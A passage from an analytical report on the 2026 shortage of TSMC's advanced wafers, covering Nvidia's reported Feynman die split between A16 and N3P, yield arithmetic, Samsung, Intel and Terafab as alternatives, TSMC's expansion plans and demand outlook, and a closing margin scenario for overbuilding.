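Moving half of the circuits saves much more than half of the A16 wafers, because each flaw ruins a smaller die. In the second row, which is closer to a young process, the saving is about 80%. The total number of wafers also falls. At $30,000 for an A16 wafer and $22,000 for a 3nm wafer, the silicon for each processor in the first row costs about $640 instead of $1,040.

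The table overstates the advantage of the split because it leaves out the area for the connections, the processors that fail during stacking, and the spare circuits that let Nvidia sell large dies with flaws. Nvidia has kept using full-sized dies for its GPUs, so the real advantage must be smaller than the table shows. Each additional die also needs its own layout, masks and tests, and stacked dies are harder to cool.

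Moving circuits from A16 to N3P would also increase power use, because a circuit on N3P might use about 1.8 times as much power as it would on A16 at the same speed. If the circuits that move would have used 10% of the processor's power on A16, its total power use would rise by 8%. If they would have used 30%, the total would rise by 24%, which would cancel a large part of A16's benefit. "Only the most critical parts" could describe either case, and the difference matters far more to Nvidia's customers than the split itself.

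AMD had already divided its MI400 between N2 and N3 without a shortage forcing it to. Nvidia was planning stacked dies before the report appeared, so it may always have intended to make some of Feynman's dies on N3P. A forced redesign would mean that Nvidia had wanted those dies on A16 and changed its mind because TSMC could not supply them. Earlier reports said that Feynman would use A16, but none said that every die would.

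If Nvidia did move compute dies off A16, capacity or yield is a likelier reason than wafer price. BNP Paribas estimates that moving a compute die from N3P to A16 adds $300–400 to its cost, according to longform.social. The prices above imply roughly the same increase, since an $8,000 difference spread over 29 working dies is $276 each. Either amount is small compared with the tens of thousands of dollars Nvidia charges for an AI GPU.

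### Can A16 be short if Nvidia is the only customer?

Reports in the autumn of 2025 linked Nvidia more and more closely to TSMC's A16 process. In September, Taiwan's Commercial Times said that Nvidia was considering A16 and might be among the first to use it. By the end of October, TechNode's *NVIDIA secures exclusive access to TSMC's A16 process* (2025) described Nvidia as reportedly the sole customer and said that Nvidia and TSMC were testing the process together, while Apple had not started talks. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Reportedly The First & Only Customer For TSMC's Bleeding-Edge A16 Process* cited DIGITIMES, which also called Nvidia the first and only customer and expected Apple to go from 2nm directly to A14, the next full generation.

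None of this came from TSMC or Nvidia, and "sole customer" may only have meant that nobody else had committed yet. But if Nvidia was the only A16 customer, it seems odd that it could not get enough wafers.

One explanation is that A16 and ordinary 2nm production need the same machines. Tom's Hardware describes A16 as essentially N2P with the new power wiring, so TSMC could make the transistors for both on the same lines. TSMC counts A16 as part of its 2nm family, and Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) reports that the 70% annual growth rate TSMC gave at its symposium covers both. Orders for N2 from Apple and others would then leave less capacity for A16, even if none of those customers wanted A16. In that case, the two March stories would describe the same shortage.

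The equipment for working on the back of the wafer could also be the bottleneck. That is less likely, because TSMC would have had to buy too little of it despite knowing Nvidia's plans years ahead. DIGITIMES reported that a plant in Kaohsiung would start mass production in 2027 to suit Nvidia's schedule. Before GTC 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Offer First Look at Feynman at GTC 2026* relayed a report that TSMC was already expanding A16 capacity to meet Nvidia's demand. Still, Nvidia could have raised its forecast faster than TSMC was adding tools.

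Feynman could need many wafers. In April, TSMC (2026) announced a package for 2028 with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of HBM. If all ten were 800 mm² A16 dies and each wafer yielded 29 working dies, one wafer would supply the compute dies for fewer than three processors. Nvidia has not said whether Feynman will use that package.

Although 3nm was TSMC's most crowded process in 2026, moving dies to N3P could still help Nvidia avoid a shortage, because Feynman needs its wafers mainly in 2028. By then, some of Rubin's production may be winding down, and more phone makers will have moved to 2nm. TSMC also announced three additional 3nm factories in April, a few weeks after the report. It may have told Nvidia, its largest customer, about them earlier, but there is no evidence that it did.

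### A16's schedule

TSMC had planned to start volume production of A16 in the second half of 2026, but at its symposium on 22 April, a month after the redesign report, it listed the process under 2027. Kevin Zhang, a TSMC senior vice president, said A16 would still be ready in 2026, but that "actual product ramp depends on customers". He said TSMC expected volume production to begin in 2027.

The dates give little support for linking this delay to a redesign, although Nvidia is the customer most likely to set A16's pace. DIGITIMES had given 2027 for the Kaohsiung plant months before anyone wrote about a redesign. If manufacturing and packaging take four to six months, a product for the second half of 2028 needs large numbers of wafers from about the beginning of that year. Production in 2027 leaves time for samples and for improving the yield, so Nvidia probably never needed A16 in volume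 in 2026.

Zhang's answer also shows that in April TSMC was waiting for its customers' products, at least for the first year of production. A shortage could still come in 2028, when Feynman reaches high volume, but in March 2026 a shortage would have meant a disagreement about production lines that TSMC had not yet built.

### Reports since March

On 14 August DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia was moving engineers and suppliers on to Feynman, and that the platform was expected to use A16. IT之家's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU"Feynman"使用台积电A16制程* (2026) summarises the article, which also mentions more SoIC stacking, custom HBM and optical links built into the package. It does not mention a shortage of A16 or a move to N3P.

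This weakens the idea that Nvidia had given up on A16, but cnYES had not claimed that. A Feynman chip with A16 compute dies stacked on N3P dies would fit both reports. Supply-chain sources quoted by the Chinese technology site 快科技 on the same day said that TSMC had raised its plans for SoIC from 20,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 50,000 at the end of 2027, partly because Feynman's production schedule had moved forward. A divided design would need the extra stacking capacity, although AMD was also asking for more. The earlier schedule is harder to reconcile with a late redesign, which would normally delay production.

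In July the Commercial Times reported that Nvidia would make its Rosa CPU on 2nm and possibly on A16. Using A16 for the CPU would be surprising if Nvidia really had to save it for the most critical parts of its GPU. Nvidia might also move some of the work away from TSMC, since Mujtaba (2026), in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA*, reported that Intel was close to a packaging and wafer deal for Feynman.

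Neither company appears to have confirmed or denied the redesign. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen 'Feynman' GPUs to be built with TSMC's 1.6 nm A16* notes that they had not responded to the August report either. TSMC's prepared remarks to investors in April, July and October did not mention Feynman. This omission is weak evidence either way, because TSMC rarely discusses its customers' unreleased products.

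The number of A16 wafers Nvidia requested and the number TSMC offered are unknown, as are the number of dies in Feynman and the process used for each. Nvidia will probably disclose some of this before the launch, but a Feynman with dies on both A16 and N3P would not prove the March report right. Only Nvidia's plans from before March 2026 could show whether it had wanted to make the N3P dies on A16.

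## Samsung and other alternatives to TSMC

Outside China, a chip designer that cannot get enough advanced wafers from TSMC can try two other foundries, Samsung and Intel. Both had a 2nm-class chip on the market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). That was about half a year before the first phones with TSMC's 2nm processors. But TSMC's share of the foundry market rose slightly in the first half of the year, and Samsung's fell. Many of the orders the press has linked to Samsung since then are for chips due in 2027 or 2028.

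### Why changing foundry takes years

A chip design starts as a description of what the circuits should do, written in a specialised programming language. The designer can take that description to another foundry with few changes, but most of the later work depends on the process:

1. The designer turns the description into a layout, using a library of small ready-made circuits such as logic gates and memory cells. Samsung's transistors differ from TSMC's in size, speed and power use, so its library is different and the designer has to do the layout again.
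2. The layout must obey the foundry's design rules, which set the width of each wire, the gaps between shapes and much else. A layout that follows TSMC's rules will break Samsung's.
3. Most chips contain blocks licensed from other companies, such as the circuits that connect to memory. The owner of each block has to adapt it to the new process and test it there.
4. The foundry makes masks and test chips. Engineers measure the chips, correct errors and often need a second version.
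5. The customer qualifies the chip by running samples hot and at high voltage for weeks or months to see how soon they fail. Meanwhile the foundry works on the yield.

On TSMC's July call, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked Wei about competition from Samsung and Intel. Wei said adopting a new process takes "about five years". That is the top of the range he gave in January, and he has an interest in making a switch sound slow. But several of the rumoured Samsung orders are for 2028, so customers seem to be planning on a similar timescale.

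By Wei's January figures, a chip designer that started work with Samsung in April 2026, after the March reports, would have a product ready between spring 2028 and spring 2029 and reach full volume between 2029 and 2031. Switching could therefore help during the shortage only if the designer had begun well before March.

Companies don't publish the cost of a second design, so this example assumes $500 million. That adds $5 to the cost of each chip if spread over 100 million phone processors, or $5,000 if spread over 100,000 AI accelerators. If a designer earns $10,000 of profit on each extra accelerator it can make, the second design pays for itself after 50,000 of them. Nvidia or Google could easily justify the expense, but a small company probably could not.

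For the largest companies, a shortage of engineers is a more serious limit than money, and Samsung is short of them too. In July, *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung was considering outsourcing some or all of the layout work on a Google chip because its 2nm customers were keeping its own staff busy.

### Samsung's 2nm process

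Samsung's 2nm process, called SF2, uses nanosheet transistors like those in TSMC's N2. Its first product was the Exynos 2600, a processor for Samsung's own phones. In October Samsung said it would begin volume production of a mobile chip on the second generation of the process before the end of the year (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*).

Samsung got a 2nm phone chip to market before TSMC, but a company can launch its own chip while the yield is still too low to attract outside customers. In March, Farooqui (2026) described Samsung's 2nm yields as reportedly satisfactory, without giving a number. Other reports that month put them at about 60% for some chips, compared with 60–70% at TSMC. It is unclear who first supplied these figures.

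#### Comparing yields

The March figures make Samsung look close to TSMC, but they mean little without the size of the chips. In the simple yield model used earlier, a process with a given flaw rate produces yields on two dies of different sizes that are related by

$$Y_2 = Y_1^{A_2/A_1}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the areas of the dies. The table shows what a 60% yield would imply, depending on which chip it describes:

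| Chip with a 60% yield | Flaws per cm² | Yield of a 100 mm² phone processor | Yield of an 800 mm² AI die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm² | 2.04 | 13% | almost zero |
| 100 mm² | 0.51 | 60% | 2% |
| 400 mm² | 0.13 | 88% | 36% |
| 800 mm² | 0.06 | 94% | 60% |

A foundry with a 60% yield on a phone processor has eight times as many flaws per unit of area as one with a 60% yield on a die the size of Rubin's.

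Even when both foundries make chips of the same size, the relative gap between their yields widens as the chips get larger. If the March figures describe 100 mm² phone processors, and Samsung's yield is 60% and TSMC's is 70%, Samsung would produce 14% fewer working chips per wafer. On an 800 mm² die, the yields would be 1.7% and 5.8%, so Samsung would produce 71% fewer. Spare circuits would raise both yields and narrow the gap, but an accelerator designer would still lose a much larger share of its working chips by choosing Samsung than a phone maker would.

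Companies can also define a working chip differently. A die may work but run too slowly, or use too much power, for its intended product. Yields from test circuits also make comparisons harder. Wei said in July that A14, a process TSMC plans to put into volume production in 2028, already had a yield of nearly 90% on a block of test memory. That is far above the March figures for N2, which was already in volume production.

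Later evidence suggests that yield was still Samsung's main problem. Counterpoint Research's *Global semiconductor foundry market share* called improving yield Samsung's major target after the second quarter. According to 권, Samsung listed stabilising the 2nm yield among its tasks in October. On 2 December, Lee still called yield the key to whether Samsung could benefit from TSMC's shortage.

### Taylor and Samsung's capacity

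Samsung is building its main site for 2nm customers in Taylor, Texas. It told investors on 29 October that the first factory there would start operating in 2027 and that the company would expand its 8nm, 4nm and 2nm capacity. Three days earlier, *엔비디아·브로드컴 손잡고 美테일러 증설* (고, 2026) reported that construction of a second Taylor factory was getting fully under way.

Samsung doesn't publish its capacity for each process, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Its foundry business earned $3.26 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). If all of that had come from advanced wafers at $20,000 each, Samsung would have sold about 54,000 a month. TSMC's reported 3nm capacity alone was about three times that. Samsung also makes many older chips for televisions and PCs, so it probably sold well under 54,000 advanced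 wafers a month. It may also have had idle lines, so its capacity could have been higher than its sales.

Samsung could not have absorbed TSMC's unmet demand. TSMC earned about $12 billion from 3nm and 2nm wafers in the second quarter. If demand exceeded supply by 30–50%, as analysts assumed in July, the unmet demand was worth $3.6–6 billion a quarter, more than Samsung's whole foundry business earned.

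Samsung's spare capacity may soon disappear too. Kang Seok-chae, a vice president in its foundry division, told investors that demand for 8nm and newer processes would greatly exceed capacity in 2027 and that Samsung expected to run those lines at more than 100%. If he is right, customers who turn to Samsung late could have to wait there as well.

### Orders with good evidence

Samsung's best-documented outside order is from Tesla. *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, in Tom's Hardware, puts the deal at $16.5 billion. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that Samsung had won work on two Tesla processors, AI5 and AI6, but that Tesla was also using TSMC for both. Tesla has to pay for two versions of each chip, but it has another supplier if one foundry is late.

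In October, Samsung said a large customer's new 2nm product would enter volume production in the second half of 2027. 권's account does not name the customer, but Tesla is a likely candidate. If the customer is Tesla, Samsung will have earned little from Tesla's 2nm wafers by the end of 2026.

The Nvidia order may be moving faster. Chiam and colleagues wrote that Samsung had joined Nvidia's data-centre supply chain, but did not name the part. The part was probably the LPU, because Samsung planned to start volume production of a large customer's neural processor, another name for an AI chip, in the last quarter of 2026. The process is 4nm, so the order would be little evidence of whether Nvidia trusts Samsung's newest technology.

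Samsung and Broadcom have reportedly signed a strategic agreement, which could lead to orders but is not itself an order for a particular chip.

It is hard to tell from Samsung's latest results how profitable this work is. Its chip business made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Nearly all of that must have come from memory, because the foundry's second-quarter revenue equals only about 3% of the chip business's third-quarter revenue. In June, Farooqui had reported in *Samsung Foundry could finally return to profit after four years* (2026) that the foundry might make a profit in the third quarter after losing billions of dollars every year since 2022. In October, Samsung said the foundry's results had improved from the previous quarter,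 helped by 4nm base dies for its own HBM, but 고 still described a profit as something Samsung hoped for.

### Rumoured orders

The press has linked Samsung with many more customers:

- Google was in talks about making part of its next TPU on Samsung's 2nm process, according to Shaik (2026), in *Samsung could make a part of Google's next-gen chip using 2nm tech*. Wang's July article identified the part as an input/output die for the tenth-generation TPU. Such a die handles communication, so another foundry could still make the dies that do the arithmetic.
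- Samsung was competing to make Amazon's Graviton 6 and Google's Axion 3, both server CPUs, according to TecStudio's *Samsung pode fabricar CPUs de 2 nm para Amazon e Google* (2026). Volume orders would begin only in 2028. In early December Lee described the two companies as still considering Samsung.
- AMD was discussing CPU production in 2028, according to Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks with AMD for 2028 CPU Production*.
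- Meta and Anthropic were considering Samsung for their own processors, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry comeback builds as Meta, Anthropic weigh chip deals*.
- Faraday, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for others, was helping Samsung to win a 2nm chip for cloud AI, according to Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry Taps Taiwan Partner Faraday to Land 2nm Cloud AI Chip*.

TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Samsung had received orders from, or was negotiating with, Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and the Chinese carmaker BYD. The list of names alone doesn't show which companies have placed orders and which are still negotiating.

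No customer appears to have publicly confirmed any of the rumoured orders by early December. But Samsung said in October that it expected to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025, and that customers placing new orders included large cloud companies. At least one of the rumours about Google or Amazon may therefore be right. Samsung did not say how many projects it had in 2025 or how many wafers the new ones would need.

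The 2028 date for the server CPUs is tight if Amazon and Google had not chosen a foundry by December 2026, because two to three years of preparation starting then would end between December 2028 and December 2029. Unless they have already started design work with Samsung, volume production will probably come later than TecStudio reported.

### Intel

Intel makes its Panther Lake laptop processors on 18A, its equivalent of a 2nm process. 18A has nanosheet transistors and power wiring on the back of the wafer, a combination that TSMC will first offer with A16. Tom's Hardware put 18A's yield at 70% in a November headline, but that figure, like Samsung's 60%, is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the chip. Intel's next process, 14A, is its main hope of winning large outside customers.

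Intel's foundry has very few outside customers so far, though Microsoft and possibly Nvidia may change that. It earned $307 million from them in all of 2025, less than TSMC took in on an average day in the second quarter of 2026. Intel also still depends on TSMC. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in June that Intel would continue to have TSMC make advanced chips, according to a news item published alongside Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*.

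Political support gives American companies another reason to use Intel. The US government bought about a tenth of Intel in August 2025, and Chiam and colleagues argued that any company sending work to Intel would earn the administration's goodwill. But a customer could earn much of it with a small order or a packaging contract while keeping its most important chips at TSMC.

### Terafab

Elon Musk wants to build his own chip factory, Terafab, in Texas. In April Wei responded to the plan by saying that there are no shortcuts in building factories, as the headline of Nenni's article put it. By October Wei was negotiating with Musk. Shilov (2026) reported on 3 October, in *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*, that Musk had confirmed the talks, that Intel was the only other named partner, and that the factory would supply only Tesla, SpaceX and xAI.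 Two days later, *TSMC in talks with Musk over potential role in Texas Terafab* (Times of Oman, 2026) described the talks as at an early stage.

TSMC first acknowledged them publicly on 15 October, according to *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026). On that day's earnings call, Wei's one firm condition was that TSMC must operate the factory (Duprey, 2026, *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab*).

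If Musk accepts, Terafab would be closer to another TSMC factory with guaranteed customers than to an alternative to TSMC. If Musk's companies also paid to build it, they would bear much of the loss if demand fell, which would remove TSMC's main reason for building cautiously. TSMC has good reasons to insist on control, since its yields depend on knowledge it would not want to share with Intel or with a customer planning to make its own chips.

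Terafab would come too late to relieve the present shortage. If an agreement were reached in late 2026 and the project followed Wei's usual schedule, it would produce its first wafers in late 2028 or 2029 and reach full output between late 2029 and 2031. Other companies would benefit only indirectly, if Tesla, SpaceX and xAI needed less capacity elsewhere. Samsung could lose business, because Tesla is its best-documented outside customer for advanced chips.

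### How much work has moved

Market shares show no shift from TSMC to Samsung by the middle of 2026. The figures for the first quarter come from TrendForce's *Strong AI Demand and Early Consumer Electronics Inventory Build* (2026). The revenue for the last quarter of 2025 follows from the growth rates that TrendForce gives:

| | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC revenue | $33.7 billion | $35.9 billion | $40.2 billion |
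| Samsung foundry revenue | $3.4 billion | $3.2 billion | $3.26 billion |
| TSMC share | | 72% | 72.5% |
| Samsung share | | 6.5% | 5.9% |

TSMC's quarterly revenue grew by $6.5 billion over two quarters, twice Samsung's entire quarterly foundry revenue, which fell by about 4% over the same period. Samsung raised its prices for 5nm and newer processes during the second quarter, so it may have sold no more wafers than in the first. Counterpoint Research, which includes the work Samsung's foundry does for Samsung's own chip designers, puts Samsung's market share slightly higher, at about 7%. By that measure, Samsung had 10% in the second quarter of 2024 and TSMC had 65%.

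The other eight foundries in TrendForce's top ten did much better than Samsung. Their revenue grew by about 13% in the second quarter, slightly faster than TSMC's. Most of them make older types of chip, and TrendForce attributes much of the growth to PC and television makers stocking up early and to demand for power chips. The AI boom was therefore bringing work to TSMC's competitors, but little of it was work that only Samsung or Intel could take from TSMC.

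These figures are a poor measure of the shortage's long-term effect, since a foundry earns most of its revenue from designs that customers began years before. The orders Samsung is winning now would appear in its revenue mainly from 2027, and even then the change could be modest. If Samsung earned all $16.5 billion from Tesla within five years, that would add about a quarter to its current foundry revenue, but only 1.5 percentage points to its market share, based on the market's size in the second quarter. In July, Wang's sources thought Samsung's longer-term order backlog could approach 50 trillion won, or about $33 billion, which is less than TSMC earns in a quarter.

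### Can the shortage help rivals catch up?

Samsung has long needed large orders to improve its yield, but customers with large orders choose the foundry that already has the best yield. A shortage can bring Samsung those orders, because a mediocre yield is better for customers than no wafers at all. Chiam and colleagues made a similar argument in March, writing that TSMC's technical lead matters less to customers who cannot get enough wafers.

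Wei disagrees. He told Chan in July that government support and money are welcome, but that technology, manufacturing and customer trust decide who wins. In June, according to Wang's report on TSMC's annual meeting, Wei said that his South Korean competitor had set a goal twenty years ago of catching up within ten years, and he called it "totally a pipe dream".

Samsung has the money to invest, since its chip business earned more in the third quarter than TSMC planned to invest in all of 2026. Chan asked whether rivals might use such profits to buy more of ASML's lithography machines, and Wei did not answer that part of the question. TSMC also has an advantage in trust that Samsung can't easily remove, because Samsung sells its own phones and processors and so competes with some of the companies whose designs it would make.

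More orders will help Samsung learn, but TSMC is learning too. Suppose that a process's flaw rate falls by a fifth each time its total wafer output doubles, and that Samsung has made an eighth as many 2nm wafers as TSMC. Samsung is then three doublings behind and has almost twice the flaw rate. If TSMC has 0.20 flaws per square centimetre, its yield on a phone processor is 82% and Samsung's is 68%. On an 800 mm² die, TSMC's yield is 20% and Samsung's is 4%. Doubling Samsung's output would not close the gap if TSMC's output doubled too, and TSMC expects the yearly capacity of its 2nm family to more than double in 2027.

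The evidence up to December supports Wei's view on the largest AI dies, where Samsung has no confirmed 2nm order from a leading accelerator designer. Samsung's chances are better with smaller dies and with customers such as Tesla that are willing to pay for two versions of a chip. A second supplier can be worth having for those customers even if Samsung never catches up with TSMC.

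## What TSMC has built and planned since March 2026

Samsung and Intel could take only a small part of the work TSMC had no room for, so most customers had to wait for TSMC to expand. TSMC announced larger expansion plans on each of its earnings calls in April, July and October 2026. But none of the new 3nm factories will start volume production before 2027, and by October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

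### The new plants

| Plant | Process | Planned start of volume production | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | 3nm | First half of 2027 | April |
| Arizona, second factory | 3nm | Second half of 2027, narrowed in October to the third quarter | Included in the April plan |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second factory | 3nm | 2028 | April |
| Tainan, one more factory | 3nm | First half of 2028 | October |
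| Arizona, at least four more plants, including packaging | 2nm and newer for the wafer factories | No date | July |
| Texas | Undecided | No date; TSMC is still assessing the location | October |

TSMC described the April plan as three new 3nm factories, but only the first Tainan plant seems to have been a new project. The Arizona building was already finished, and the press had reported in March that it would make 3nm wafers from the second half of 2027. In Kumamoto, TSMC chose 3nm for a second factory it was already planning.

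In July TSMC raised its capital expenditure budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It also announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total for the site to $265 billion. When analysts asked twice for a timetable, Wei said that TSMC had a plan but no firm schedule, and that the pace would depend on the market and on customers. The $100 billion is therefore little help in predicting supply in any particular year, and TSMC can slow the project if demand weakens.

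The middle of the 2026 range rose by $8 billion, or 15%, but Wei did not say how much of that would cover higher tool prices. If equipment and construction prices had risen by 5%, about $3 billion of the increase would buy no extra capacity.

Accounts of the October call differ on how many factories TSMC is building. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) gives nearly 25. The article by 张 gives nearly 25 projects in its summary but nearly 20 factories in its transcript, and AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026) also gives nearly 20. Nearly 20 is more likely to be right, because Wei then listed 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, a total of 18 or 19. These include packaging plants, and some will not open for several years.

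Factories abroad also cost more to run. Huang said in October that they would take nearly two percentage points off TSMC's gross margin in 2026, and three to four points over the next few years as more American plants open. TSMC's 2026 revenue would be about $176 billion, based on its results so far and its fourth-quarter forecast, so each point is worth almost $1.8 billion.

### How much the 3nm plants will add, and when

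A new factory takes one to two years to reach full output, so the start dates make the relief look closer than it is. The table below assumes that each 3nm plant starts in the middle of its announced period and that output then rises steadily for 18 months. It measures output in full plants, so 0.5 means half of what one plant makes in a year at full output:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
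| Tainan, announced in April | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Arizona, second factory | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Tainan, announced in October | 0 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Kumamoto, second factory | 0 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Total | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Together, the four plants add about a quarter of one plant's output in 2027. The plants may differ in size, and TSMC could fill one faster than this, but even if output rose twice as fast, the 2027 total would be only about half of one plant's output. The table counts wafers when they enter production, and finished chips come months later, so most of the Arizona plant's first wafers will reach customers in 2028.

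Moving the Arizona plant forward helped very little with 2027, because TSMC had already promised it for the second half of that year and the new date is the third quarter.

### Why TSMC expected 2027 to be tighter

TSMC's supply outlook for 2027 got worse during the year. When the analyst Gokul Hariharan asked in April how long the shortage would last, Wei said he expected supply to remain very tight. In July Hariharan asked whether TSMC would still be short at the end of 2027 despite the larger budget, and Wei replied, "You want me to give you a guarantee, right?" In October TSMC said that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026 because customers kept asking for more (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). But Wei also said on that call that he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

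The gap between demand and supply could widen even as TSMC's 3nm capacity grows by a third. The reported capacity figures imply that average output will rise from 152,500 wafers a month in 2026 to 202,500 in 2027. If demand in 2026 was 30% above supply, the bottom of the range that analysts assumed in July, customers would have wanted about 198,000 wafers a month and gone without about 46,000 of them.

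TSMC forecasts that its revenue from AI accelerators will grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. If AI chips make up 60% of the demand for 3nm and grow by 57%, while other demand stays the same, total demand will rise by 34%, almost as fast as capacity. The shortfall would still grow by nearly 40% from the year before, to about 64,000 wafers a month in 2027. Wei said in July that AI demand was growing faster than the forecast. If it grew by 70%, the shortfall would be about 79,000 wafers a month, or 39% of supply.

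This estimate treats growth in revenue as growth in wafers, although some of that growth will come from higher prices and from chips on 2nm. It also relies on the analysts' 30%, which Wei declined to confirm. But it shows that TSMC could expect a worse shortage without a sudden jump in orders, because if demand starts well above supply and both grow at the same rate, the shortfall in wafers grows too.

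#### Equipment

TSMC could add more capacity in 2027 only by installing machines in space it already had, and by October those machines were scarce. Huang had been more optimistic in July, when he foresaw no bottlenecks. His July and October statements could both be right if TSMC had ordered enough machines for its July plan and then wanted more. AlphaSense's summary of the October call also lists rising prices for tools, materials and labour.

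On the July call, Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley said ASML had announced the day before that it would expand its capacity to build EUV lithography machines for 2028. Until then, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the memory makers have to share what ASML can build. TSMC probably has a good place in the queue because it tends to order early, but that doesn't help a customer who asks for more wafers late.

TSMC is also directing most of its growth to its newest processes. It said in October that its total capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. The reported plans for 3nm and 2nm imply an average of about 110,000 more wafers a month in 2027 than in 2026. That is 1.3 million a year, or 8% of TSMC's total capacity of more than 17 million. So total capacity does not have to grow faster than usual, but nearly all of the growth has to come from the most expensive kind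 of production line.

### How TSMC checks demand

When customers' forecasts add up to more than TSMC's own estimate of the market, the company has to decide how far to trust them. Wei gave no formula for this and said in July that the company's judgement "might not be correct".

TSMC then looks at whether the cloud companies can use the chips. In October it said it considered their capital spending, finances, data centre progress and electricity supply, and that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for these limits. The teams it had sent to the United States to inspect construction and power came back with good reports, according to 张's transcript. TSMC added that it had seen no sign of demand slowing.

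The inspections are useful evidence about demand over the next year or so. A half-built data centre with a power connection is much harder to exaggerate than a forecast, and TSMC has a strong incentive to find out whether its chips will go unused. But the inspections provide little evidence about demand for chips from the factories that TSMC was announcing at the same time. The second new Tainan plant will reach full output in 2029 or 2030, and many of its chips will go to data centres that nobody has begun to build.

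On the day of TSMC's October call, the chairman of Delta Electronics, 郑平, said that the four big American cloud companies would spend 4.7 times as much in 2026 as in 2022, while investment in power systems had grown only about 1.8 times. He called the gap in power supply a key challenge for AI. Delta sells power equipment, so he has an interest in making that argument, and data-centre spending does not require equal spending on the grid. Still, he and TSMC could both be right. The sites that can be inspected in 2026 belong to companies that arranged their power years earlier, and the power shortage could affect later sites.

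A site visit also cannot show who is ultimately paying for a data centre. The analyst Jim Fontanelli pointed out in July that some of TSMC's direct customers were financing or investing in the companies that buy AI chips. Wei said that TSMC did not do this itself. But a data centre built with a loan from a chip designer to its customer looks the same to an inspector as one paid for out of profits, and the orders may stop when the lending does.

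By October, rumours had emerged that customers were reselling their wafer allocations. 三立新聞網's *台積電、馬斯克Terafab「談新廠合作」？* reports that Wei reaffirmed a strict ban on subletting or auctioning them. Resale would undermine TSMC's checks, because a customer who could sell unused wafers at a profit would have reason to ask for more than it needed. But if the rumours were true, somebody was willing to pay extra for wafers, which suggests a real shortage.

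### The fall in chip shares

Investors were already selling chip shares when TSMC reported that demand was not slowing. On 15 October, Samsung, SK Hynix and the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron and Kioxia all fell sharply, and Focus Taiwan reported that Taiwan's main share index had its sixth-largest one-day loss in points. 박 attributes the falls to calls for slower AI development, doubts about the returns on AI spending and how companies would finance it, and American inflation figures that made higher interest rates more likely.

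The selling continued after TSMC's call. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). Technology shares fell again on 4 December.

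None of this proves that orders had weakened. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, while TSMC was describing orders for the next year or two. Chip companies could sell everything they make in 2027 and still be worth less if investors had come to expect a slump in 2029. Higher interest rates also reduce the present value of distant profits, even when those profits don't change.

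But the fall can also reduce demand. When investors are nervous, it costs cloud companies and AI developers more to borrow money or sell shares to pay for data centres. If they then postpone a site, their chip suppliers order fewer wafers. TSMC made its statement of 15 October before most of the fall, so the statement can't settle the doubts that investors had in November.

TSMC's sales are also a lagging indicator. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$515 billion for August, 53% more than a year earlier, and its quarterly total implies about NT$512 billion for September. Its forecast for the fourth quarter averages about NT$565 billion a month. Most of those sales come from wafers that customers ordered before share prices fell, so they would probably look healthy even if some customers had begun to reconsider their plans for 2028.

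### What if TSMC builds too much?

Wei said in July that demand would be very strong until 2029 or 2030, but that he was not sure whether there would be "a dip" before then. A dip in 2028 or 2029 would come as the new 3nm plants approached full output.

TSMC's present margins give it a lot of protection. Suppose that it spends $62 billion in 2026 and $75 billion in 2027, the average forecast that 张 cites from Bloomberg, and writes all of it off over five years. That adds $27 billion a year to its costs. By the time the new plants are running, TSMC will have finished writing off most of the $66 billion it spent in 2021 and 2022, which removes about $13 billion. If demand then stopped growing or fell, and TSMC could not cut any other costs, the result would be:

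| | Revenue | Cost of making the chips | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, with TSMC's forecast for the last quarter | $176 billion | $59 billion | 66% |
| Revenue stays at the 2026 level | $176 billion | $73 billion | 58% |
| Revenue falls 20% | $141 billion | $73 billion | 48% |
| Revenue falls 40% | $106 billion | $73 billion | 31% |

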